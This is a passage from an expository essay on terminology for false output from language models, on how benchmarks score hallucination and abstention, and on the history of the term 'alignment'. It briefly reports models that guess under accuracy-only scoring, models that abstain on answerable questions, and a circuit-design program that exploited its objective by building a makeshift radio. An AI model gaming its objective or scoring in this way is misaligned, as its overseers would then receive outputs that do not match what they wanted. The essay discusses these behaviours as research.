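Most of the proposed replacements sound good when the example is an invented court case. The differences between them show up in less convenient examples. Suppose that a model

- cites an article that does not exist;
- gives the same wrong date for a treaty every time anyone asks;
- summarises a company's annual report and adds the year the company was founded, which is correct but not in the report.

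Smith and colleagues define confabulation as producing incorrect narrative details without recognising that they are incorrect. "Fabrication" and "error" have their everyday meanings. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, take "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished it from lying. A liar misrepresents the facts, whereas bullshit "need not be false" (Frankfurt, quoted on Language Log). Bullshitters conceal what they are up to, for instance that they are trying to impress and don't mind whether they are right. Hicks and colleagues call this *hard* bullshit. They add a *soft* kind, which is produced without regard for the truth but need not involve an attempt to deceive.

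| Term | Invented citation | Same wrong date every time | True fact missing from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Yes | Yes, if it means false about the world | Yes, if it means unfaithful to the source |
| Confabulation | Yes | Not if the model learned the wrong date | No |
| Soft bullshit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fabrication | Yes | Not if the model learned the wrong date | No |
| Error | Yes | Yes | Only if the task ruled out additions |

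All the terms fit an invented citation, which Thornton used as an example of confabulation. "Error" is the least informative, because it would also cover a misprinted page number. "Fabrication" is more exact, and many practitioners in Venkit and colleagues' survey preferred it, but in research and in court it usually means knowingly making something up. Berberette and colleagues use a narrower term, "source amnesia", for a case in which they asked the model LLaMA-2 for a source for its description of detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter. The model named a nonexistent article and summarised it. In people, source amnesia means remembering a fact but not where one learned it, which might explain a missing citation but not an invented one.

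A wrong date that the model repeats is harder to classify. De Boer and colleagues hold that a model which repeats a mistake from its training data "is simply misinformed", not confabulating. Farquhar and colleagues also exclude consistently wrong answers, because they reserve the word for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* similarly separates "systematic hallucinations" from confabulation. These distinctions are useful to an engineer, since bad training data and unstable guessing need different remedies, but much less useful to the person who received the date. Asking again will show whether the answer varies, but if it doesn't, the user cannot tell whether the model copied the date from somewhere or keeps producing the same bad guess. The user can still establish that the date is a false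 statement by checking a good encyclopedia.

In the annual report example, neither "confabulation" nor "fabrication" fits, because the founding year is correct. "Hallucination" fits only in its older sense of departing from a source, and most people would be surprised to hear it used for a true statement.

Only "bullshit" fits all three cases without qualification, because it fits everything the model writes, including the sentences it took correctly from the annual report. Hicks and colleagues would accept that, since their claim is about the whole activity: the programs "cannot themselves be concerned with truth". But a word that applies equally to the good and bad sentences in a summary doesn't help anyone who has to correct it or count its faults. It is also less clear than it used to be that companies build these products without regard for truth. Raters now mark down unsupported claims,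 many products search the web before answering, and the people who shape the answers often care whether they are true, even if the model itself may care about nothing.

For a court or a newspaper, the best option in all three cases is probably a short description: an invented citation, a repeated wrong date, or an unsupported addition. Writers can use these descriptions without knowing how the model produced the text.

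### Whether confabulation is less anthropomorphic

Smith and colleagues say one advantage of "confabulation" is that it does not imply consciousness or subjective experience. Brender disagreed when Thornton proposed the same word. Confabulation is usually defined as producing a false memory "without the intention of deceit", and Brender argued that talking about intention implies goals and aims, which arguably makes the software seem alive.

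Brender's point has force even though the definition denies the intention, because people normally deny an intention only where there could have been one. It would be strange to reassure someone that a broken clock was not trying to deceive them. The clinical description also assumes more than a lack of deceit. According to de Boer and colleagues, people who confabulate typically believe that their memories are accurate, and the condition reflects a breakdown "within a conscious system". They point out that language models have no memory of personal experiences, and they limit the likeness to observable behaviour, such as filling gaps with something coherent. Replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" means treating the model as someone with a memory and beliefs instead of as a perceiver, which is hardly less human.

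Smith and colleagues recognised the risk and said they did not want to make language models seem human, but the rest of their article makes this hard to believe. Doctors often see confabulation after damage to the right side of the brain, so Smith and colleagues compared a language model to a left hemisphere working alone, fluent and overconfident. In this analogy, a doctor who checks the model's output takes the role of the right hemisphere. By McDermott's test, if everyone called the model G0034, it would still be a good idea for a doctor to check what it writes about a patient, so the comparison to hemispheres adds nothing to the argument. Smith and colleagues also predicted that developers would connect several specialised models, much like the regions of the brain. De Boer and colleagues describe such designs, in which one model checks another, but this does not show that the metaphor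 led anyone to them.

"Bullshit" has the same problem. Hard bullshit requires an attempt to deceive, and even soft bullshit suggests a speaker who could have cared about the truth and didn't. The term applies more naturally to a lawyer who files a chatbot's text without reading it than to the chatbot.

The grammar of a replacement term matters as well as its meaning. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a verb such as "says" can encourage readers to treat its subject as an intentional speaker. "Confabulates", "fabricates" and "bullshits" also need a subject, and the model is the obvious choice. The noun "error" does not need one, so it is the least anthropomorphic of the candidate terms, unless someone writes that the AI "made an error", the wording used in the agent version of the Dr. A.I. experiment.

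On this evidence, "confabulation" is a modest improvement on "hallucination" for chatbots that answer without a source, because it better describes gap-filling. It still describes software as if it were a person, but NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen it for its guidance.

### The 2026 campaign and the case for keeping the word

In 2026 critics turned from the accuracy of the metaphor to the interests behind it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) defines "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting". A speaker glosslights by using a word that the audience will understand in its familiar sense, while being able to fall back on a narrow technical one. For example, if a company says that its new model hallucinates less than people do, listeners may picture a mind that is usually in touch with reality. If someone objects that the model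 has no mind, the company can reply that "hallucination" is only a technical term for a kind of statistical error.

LaCroix and colleagues object when the misunderstanding is foreseeable and whoever borrowed the word could have coined a neutral one, even if speakers do not intend to mislead. They regard continued use as "wilful disregard" once it is practically certain that the public will misread the word. They do not object to all metaphors. "Reward", borrowed from the study of animal learning, helped computer scientists design algorithms that later helped neuroscientists explain how dopamine works. In that case, the metaphor was used among experts who knew its limits.

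This version of the blame argument does not depend on why anyone first chose the word, so the fact that the word is older than the chatbot industry does not refute it. The argument requires that the public misread the word in a harmful way. People readily see minds in machines that talk, whatever anyone calls the machines' mistakes. LaCroix and colleagues would need to show that "hallucination" makes this tendency worse, and the existing experiments do not show that.

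The *AI and Ethics* study, by researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada, uses the same term for a larger and more doubtful claim. Nicholas Vincent, one of the researchers, says that the language of AI is "intentionally confusing". The history of "hallucination" offers little support for this, since Tait and Mjolsness were not selling chatbots. The study's list of misleading industry terms also includes "the cloud", "open AI", "existential risk" and "bias". Critics of AI companies use the last two at least as eagerly as the companies do. If a word can mislead in the industry's favour no matter who uses it or why, the charge of glosslighting becomes very easy to make.

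Bender and Inie are more practical and offer a list of substitutions. They would replace "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", "model mistakes" with "model errors", and "hallucination" with "undesirable output". They admit that some of their suggestions are clunky, but see that as partly a good thing because it makes people stop and think. However, "undesirable output" doesn't convey that the output is false. A rude or overly long answer is also undesirable, while a false answer that flatters the user may be what the user wanted. The term also sounds more like a euphemism than "hallucination" does, and a company defending itself over an invented citation would probably welcome it.

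Smith and colleagues want to replace "hallucination", but they list "commonly understood term" among its advantages, which is the main argument for keeping it. They also describe "confabulation" as less evocative. LaCroix and colleagues observe that anyone can now say "LLMs hallucinate" without explanation, while a person who says that they don't must first explain at length what they mean. They see this as part of the manipulation. But it also means that people can immediately understand a short on-screen chatbot warning that uses the word, and a warning that had to explain "confabulation" would protect fewer people. Rehak (2023), in *The Language Labyrinth*, would like to change AI's terminology completely, but accepts that this is unrealistic because so many of the words are already fixed scientific terms. People searching for research on false output also need the word "hallucination",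 because most of that research uses it.

This defence has limits. People commonly understand that a hallucination is something wrong with an AI's answer, but the hundreds of published definitions show that they agree on little more. That shared understanding is enough for a warning or a search, but a writer making a measurement or an accusation has to say exactly what was wrong and who relied on it. A writer who does that loses little by keeping the word or dropping it. Dropping it where patients might read it seems a reasonable courtesy, even without proof of harm.

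The campaign has also reached journalism. In August 2026 a Bluesky user asked the AP Stylebook, the Associated Press's usage guide, to ban the verb "hallucinate" in news about AI. PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) quotes the request, which called the verb "an inaccurate, industry-friendly term" and used "AI fabrications" instead. PetaPixel reports that AP did not seem ready to change its position but was open to the conversation and might revisit the question. A ban would let researchers compare stories from before and after the change.

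## How definitions of hallucination became benchmark scores

Anyone who measures hallucination has to decide which outputs to count and what to divide the count by, and a broad definition doesn't settle either choice. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines hallucination as content that is incorrect, contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis, but notes that benchmarks mostly test a single task, such as answering questions or summarising a document. Each task has its own answer key, which largely determines what the score means.

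### Captions, summaries and quiz questions

CHAIR, the 2018 caption metric by Rohrbach and colleagues, works from a fixed list of 80 kinds of object and their synonyms. It picks out the listed objects that a caption names and checks them against labels and captions that people wrote for the same photograph. It gives two figures:

CHAIR (objects) = objects named that are not in the picture ÷ all objects named

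CHAIR (captions) = captions that name at least one absent object ÷ all captions

If a caption names an oven, a table and a sink, but the image has no sink, the object figure for that caption is one third. If the caption gets all three objects right but calls a white oven red, it gets a perfect score of zero, because the list does not include colours. A developer can lower the figure by improving how the program recognises objects or, much more easily, by training it to write short captions that name only the most obvious things.

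For summaries, a rater or a second model usually splits the text into separate claims and looks for each one in the source:

Hallucination rate = claims the source does not support ÷ all claims in the summary

This formula counts a true statement as a hallucination if it isn't in the source, but doesn't penalize an error repeated from the source. The surest way to score well is to stay close to the source, or even copy sentences from it. Extra knowledge about the world doesn't help and may lower the score, since a model that knows more has more to add.

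In a closed-book test there is no document. The model answers from what it learned in training, and a grader compares each answer with a stored one. If *c* answers are correct, *i* are incorrect and the model abstains on *a* questions, then

Accuracy = *c* ÷ (*c* + *i* + *a*)

Error rate = *i* ÷ (*c* + *i* + *a*)

A model can improve both its accuracy and its error rate by learning more facts or, where the rules allow it, by searching the web. Abstaining improves only the error rate, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have the best possible error rate and the worst possible accuracy.

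*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines a hallucination as any answer given when the model should have abstained. One of its tests used 100 questions without supporting evidence and counted only abstention as correct, so even a true answer from memory would have been a hallucination. The natural remedy is to instruct the model to abstain. In a separate test of 50 questions, that instruction gave GPT-4o a hallucination rate of zero, but the model also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

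### One set of answers, several hallucination rates

Suppose two models take the same closed-book test of 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| What the "hallucination rate" measures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions attempted | 33% | 8% |
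| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 11% |
| Everything except a correct answer, out of all questions | 40% | 45% |

Model B does far better than model A unless abstentions count as failures, in which case model A does better, with a failure rate of 40% compared with 45%. These rates are 100% minus each model's accuracy.

The rates of 75% and 11% follow the definition in *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it measures the share that the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. This is reasonable to measure, but it can make a very knowledgeable model look bad. A model that got 95 questions right and 5 wrong, and never abstained, would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although it gave no more wrong answers than model B.

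A denominator like this probably explains an alarming figure from spring 2026. The website Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5 had reached 57% accuracy on a knowledge benchmark called AA-Omniscience, the highest score so far, with a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both be shares of all questions. If the hallucination rate is a share of the 43% that the model did not get right, it gave wrong answers to a little under 39% of all questions. That is still a lot, but much less than a reader who saw only the headline rate would have assumed.

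Real models that know about the same amount can also have different hallucination rates because one abstains more often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models' descriptions of people, places and things with a database of facts. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each matched the database 38.8% of the time. Llama's hallucination rate was 30% and Gemma's was 58.67%, because Llama abstained on most of the remaining questions and Gemma hardly ever did. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and most users would lose patience with a model that did that.

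### The argument that accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is the most influential account of why the scoring matters. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper argues that the first stage of training makes some false statements almost unavoidable, and that benchmarks then discourage developers from removing them.

The part about training assumes, generously, that the training text contains no errors at all. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to spell words correctly. Birthdays follow none, and a model that has not seen somebody's birthday cannot work it out. To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. The model sorts them by calling a statement valid whenever it gives that statement more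 than a certain probability. They then prove that

Error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |*V*| ÷ |*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| the number of possible errors. The fraction is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and ordinary training tends to make it small. If the model sorts true birthdays from false ones little better than chance, the formula implies that most of the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

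They also derive a rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. But the rule does not explain the best-known hallucination, the invented citation. In a later version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues point out that books and articles tend to appear many times in the training text, so few should be one-offs. They suggest instead that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

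Hallucination in their sense is still avoidable, since a program that answered only from a fixed table and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Müller and colleagues describe a proof by Xu and colleagues that seems to show the opposite, that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the correct output, which includes "I don't know" if the question has an answer. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore depends on whether an abstention counts as a hallucination.

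The second part of the argument is about incentives. Under accuracy scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so it should always guess. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining.

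Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores replies to real users out of 10. A reply with factual errors or hallucinations can still get 5 or 6 there, while one that does not help the user gets 3 or 4. They also quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that specialised hallucination tests "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

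A companion post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives a real case much like models A and B. It uses SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

In the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show that the newer model, GPT-5-mini, scored lower than o4-mini partly because it left more questions unanswered. In their own run, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right. When the prompt explained that only correct answers earned credit, it got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini under the same instruction. But its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%,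 so only about one in eleven of the extra attempts was correct.

The argument is convincing about the incentive but less so about how much it has affected actual models. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA and scored lower for it, while the main leaderboards still ranked by accuracy. A developer that cares about wrong answers can evidently accept a slightly lower score. The effect should be stronger when developers also train models on the benchmark. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems used this way, in which a response earns no reward unless it contains the right number. It connects this reward to a finding by Yin that training on GSM8K led to hallucinations when models used tools. This finding is closer to causal evidence than leaderboard results are, but it concerns only one training method.

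### Penalising wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points away for wrong answers. The tester chooses a confidence threshold *t*, and each wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The model does best by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining otherwise. The two models from the worked example would score as follows:

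| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −30 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −210 | 10 |

(The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version.)

Model A attempts 30 more questions than model B but gets only 5 more right, so model B scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds a fifth of a point. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of one sixth. Someone content with answers that have a one in six chance of being true should prefer model A, and almost everyone else should prefer model B.

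No single threshold suits every use. As Kalai and colleagues note, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They therefore want benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. Some school examinations have penalised wrong answers for years. The newer proposals are to tell the model about the penalty and to change the main benchmarks instead of adding more specialised ones.

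They tested the idea on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This check reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models, with Grok 4's falling from 0.49 to 0.36. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the check. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it raised every model's average score, and GPT-5's went from 0.05 to 0.28.

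The penalty had that effect even though the models weren't told about it, so the case for open rubrics rests on other results. Without the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when it was told about the penalty. Open rubrics also made a version of the check worthwhile when wrong answers carried no penalty, but for that condition the researchers changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the penalty was not enough to make the models careful. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

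A few benchmarks have adopted scoring of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks models by

Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Models A and B would get 30 and 50. At its launch, one model attempted 42% of the questions and all the others attempted at least 65%. If the reported figures for GPT-5.5 are right, its record accuracy of 57% corresponds to an index of only about 20. Anthropic used the same +1 and −1 for a "net score" in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to Kalai and colleagues. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering, and takes off 4 points for a wrong answer, a threshold of 0.8. It does not tell the products about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold.

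Kalai and colleagues had argued, though, that adding new tests and metrics like these would not be enough. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, the four benchmarks it describes as dominating the leaderboards, still gave no credit for abstaining.

*AA-Omniscience* is a rare benchmark paper that gives a written reason for its scoring. It cites Kalai and colleagues and explains that counting only correct answers encourages hallucination. The important change was to stop treating an abstention as a failure. This is good evidence that an argument about hallucination changed how people score models. It is much weaker evidence that the word itself had an influence, since the argument would work equally well with "wrong answers" in its place, and Kalai and colleagues' theorem is about errors in general.

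Large penalties also require a reliable answer key. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions. If each error caused the grader to reject a correct answer, a model that answered every question correctly would have a measured accuracy of about 94%, but at a threshold of 0.9 it would score 35 out of 100.

### An attempt to separate confident errors from doubt

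Scoring answers as right, wrong or abstained has no category for hedged answers such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1912". Kim and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, meaning wrong answers that do not explicitly express doubt. Their reason is that a plain false statement, unlike a hedged answer, gives the reader no warning.

This definition would still cover most wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of several language models, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge did indicate a higher risk of error, but not reliably. Some questions left out a detail needed to identify who or what they were about. The models attempted 471 of these, but only 27 of the answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption.

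Kim and colleagues examined how 91 papers about text defined hallucination. The papers came from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and all had "hallucination" in the title. Of these, 40% counted any factual error, however tentatively the model stated it, while 35% counted only confident or plausible errors. Another 21% counted departures from a source, and 4% counted contradictions within a response. Only 23% distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating a model's uncertainty. Because the audit selected papers by title, it doesn't cover how researchers define the problem when they study it under another name.

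Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper, before showing them the new definitions. Twenty-three agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The gap suggests that researchers often work with a definition they would not defend, though the sample is small and the distinction is easy to agree with in principle. A large part of the reason is probably that researchers reuse existing benchmarks and so adopt their makers' decisions about what to count.

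They then propose a test that divides errors further. Each question that the model gets wrong is asked again in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, with several short instructions and five settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The question then gets one of these labels:

- *Semantic illusion*, if at least one version produces the right answer. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.
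- *Confabulation*, if every version produces a wrong answer and the model never expresses doubt.
- *Expressed uncertainty*, if the model never gets the answer right but expresses doubt at least once. Kim and colleagues do not count this as hallucination.

The test covered two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on SimpleQA and a set of trivia questions. One version of the prompt only asked for an answer, and the other added an instruction that included the words "If uncertain, say: I don't know".

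| Label | Answer-only instructions | With the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

A single instruction removed almost nine tenths of the confabulations. Kim and colleagues accept that the labels depend on the versions tested, and call them "diagnostics, not intrinsic model properties". They found that about ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels. But two laboratories could report very different amounts of confabulation in the same model if only one allowed it to say that it did not know.

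Another difficulty is that Kim and colleagues take one correct answer as a sign that the model has the knowledge somewhere, when it may have guessed. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right each time has a 79% chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts. In the typical semantic illusion, the right answer appeared in only 13% to 17% of the versions, so some of these cases may well be lucky guesses. The researchers checked that the paraphrases contained no hints, but that does not rule out lucky guesses.

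Finally, Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations and compared the results for each label. The figures are clearest for methods that rely on signs of uncertainty. In each cell below, the first number comes from the answer-only labels and the second from the labels with the extra instruction.

| Result | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
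|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination score, 0 to 1 | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| Errors missed | 34% / 50% | 36% / 36% | 23% / 31% |
| Detected errors corrected | 4% / 2% | 30% / 30% | 0% / 0.4% |

The difference in correction rates is large under both sets of labels. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected the most confabulations, but still only about 20%. This fits the idea that a model usually lacks the information if it never gives the right answer, however the question is worded. Of the 91 papers, 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge, but most of those had not tested reworded questions.

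The evidence about detection is weaker. With answer-only labels, the uncertainty-based methods missed confabulations no more often than semantic illusions. The 50% miss rate applies to the few confabulations that remained after the extra instruction, and it varied widely across methods. Methods that examine the model's internal activity found confabulations better than methods that look for doubt in its wording, as expected when the wording expresses no doubt.

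Kim and colleagues also treat the high scores for expressed uncertainty as a failure, since by their definition these cases are not hallucinations. But a question is labeled "expressed uncertainty" if the model expresses doubt under any version of it, even if its answer to the original question was false and carried no warning. A method would be right to flag such an answer, so in these cases the label conflicts with its purpose.

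### Two technical meanings of confabulation

Farquhar and colleagues had already given "confabulation" a technical meaning in *Nature* in 2024, and it is close to the opposite one. For them, a wrong answer must also be arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices. To measure this variation, they group a model's repeated answers by meaning and calculate

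*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

where *pₖ* is the share of answers with meaning *k*. If ten answers all mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If five name one protein and five name another, *H* is 0.69. A high value indicates that the model is probably confabulating.

Suppose that a model's first answer is wrong, and that it never expresses doubt when asked again. The two definitions then classify it as follows:

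| Answers when asked again | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer every time | Not confabulation | Confabulation |

Farquhar and colleagues' example about the cancer drug sotorasib would be a semantic illusion under the newer definition. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, but the 2026 paper does not cite the 2024 one.

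Both groups can appeal to the clinical meaning of confabulation. Patients who confabulate fill gaps in memory, which fits Kim and colleagues' emphasis on missing knowledge, and the details they supply can be fairly arbitrary, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' usage. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two ideas, describing confabulation as answering without enough knowledge and predicting arbitrary or inconsistent answers when the question is repeated. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which presents a benchmark of very hard questions, uses "confabulation/hallucination" as a single label for a problem that a model's poor estimates of its own accuracy may indicate.

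A detector built for confabulations in the 2024 sense can miss the most persistent ones in the 2026 sense, so the difference matters to anyone choosing a tool. Critics proposed "confabulation" partly because "hallucination" was too vague, but within a few years a claim to have reduced confabulations also needs a definition.

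## How "alignment" came to name a research field and then a training step

Alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who calls an AI system aligned should be able to say which aspect of the system is aligned, and with what. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) sorts the word's meanings by the answers to these two questions. Researchers have answered them very differently since 2014. A 2022 paper about a commercial language model answered them in a way that makes a good deal of ordinary product training count as alignment.

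### The worry before the word

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described the problem now called alignment in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, decades before anyone used that word for it. Wiener had in mind learning machines like the draughts programs of the time, which could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. An army that let such a machine decide when to launch missiles could not train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game did not match "what we actually wish for our country", the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Wiener also gave the smaller example of a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy.

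Wiener also worried that a machine working faster than people can follow may do its damage before anyone realises they should switch it off. Giving a machine the wrong goal is a different problem from correcting it too late, and researchers later disagreed about whether "alignment" covers both.

In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, called the aim "friendly AI". A commenter on Language Log's *Alignment* (2025) remembers that the phrase confused people because Yudkowsky's meaning was far from the ordinary one. According to a later account from inside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, "friendly" made it sound as though the whole problem was to give machines kind intentions. The institute wanted a more neutral term, and it and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard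 AI textbook, agreed on "alignment". If this recollection is right, the people who introduced the word chose it partly because it suggested so little, which is close to what McDermott had recommended in 1976.

### Two versions from 2014

Russell was using the word by late 2014, when he replied to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which treats fear of intelligent machines as a kind of religious belief. Russell made the same argument in his reply and in an essay for the website Edge. AI researchers usually give a machine a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and the machine looks for the action with the highest expected score. If the formula is wrong, improving the machine's decisions only helps it reach the wrong outcome. Russell wanted machines "provably aligned with human values", and suggested that they could learn those values by watching people. A household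 robot might learn from its owner that coffee is desirable in the morning, or from an English owner that tea is desirable at all times, without coming to want tea itself.

Russell therefore did not mean that engineers should install one set of values in every machine. The magazine editor Nathan Gardels later wrote about alignment in roughly those terms, and he reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that Russell called this a straw man.

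MIRI's version came out on 23 December 2014 (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). The agenda itself, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". It divides the work into getting a system to pursue the goals people give it, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the system helps its programmers correct their mistakes. To show why the first is hard, it describes a program that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Most of the agenda's open problems are about this sort of reliability, and only one of its six topics is about learning what people value.

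If a household robot threw out a box of old letters because it had learned that its owner likes a tidy room, Russell would call this a small failure of value alignment, and he expected companies to have good commercial reasons to prevent such failures. Soares and Fallenstein's definition excludes the robot because it is not smarter than a person. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a blog post about the confusion over the word, says that "alignment" was invented for the hard technical problem of existential safety, meaning the prevention of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity. That is true of MIRI's version, but Russell's already covered consumer products, so the later commercial use was less of a break than the post suggests.

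According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in writing by Yudkowsky, by Paul Christiano and by a MIRI team. The team's paper, by Taylor and colleagues (2016), moved closer to existing technology by discussing how to align advanced machine-learning systems, and many of its eight topics already interested other researchers. Christiano's essay is weaker evidence for the date because he probably changed its title later. It is now called "Prosaic AI alignment", but its web address still contains "prosaic AI control", and Christiano has said that he switched to "alignment" in 2017. By January 2017, the phrase "value alignment problem" was familiar enough at a conference on beneficial AI that *the value alignment problems problem* (2017), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, treated it as the standard name and connected it with Russell.

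### Christiano's narrower definition

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano, then at OpenAI, called an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition is modelled on a human assistant and concerns only what the system is trying to do. An assistant who misreads a note and books the wrong train is therefore still aligned with their employer, while one who books the right train but dishonestly keeps the change is not.

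Christiano's definition of alignment excludes deciding what the operator ought to want and making the AI knowledgeable enough to succeed. It also excludes locking a hostile system inside a secure computer, which had been part of "the control problem", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the wider task. Christiano had used Bostrom's term until some people objected to it. He narrowed "alignment" because the excluded problems seemed less urgent and likely to need different methods.

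Some other researchers thought the new definition would distort priorities. If "alignment" means the urgent part of the problem, then work outside it, such as protecting people from being manipulated by well-meaning machines, starts to look optional. This is plausible, but the critics did not point to any project that anyone had dropped because of the definition.

They also doubted that anyone could say where "trying" stops. Suppose a system infers its owner's wishes from behaviour, but makes such bad assumptions about people that it ends up pursuing something the owner hates. Christiano's definition doesn't settle whether the system is trying to do what the owner wants and is badly mistaken, or has a different goal.

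On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this meaning "intent alignment", a clearer name because it distinguishes the narrow meaning from broader ones. But he did not always use the narrow meaning. *AI alignment topics*, his undated note about research funding, defines alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests", and limits the funding to work on existential risk.

### InstructGPT and the users of a product

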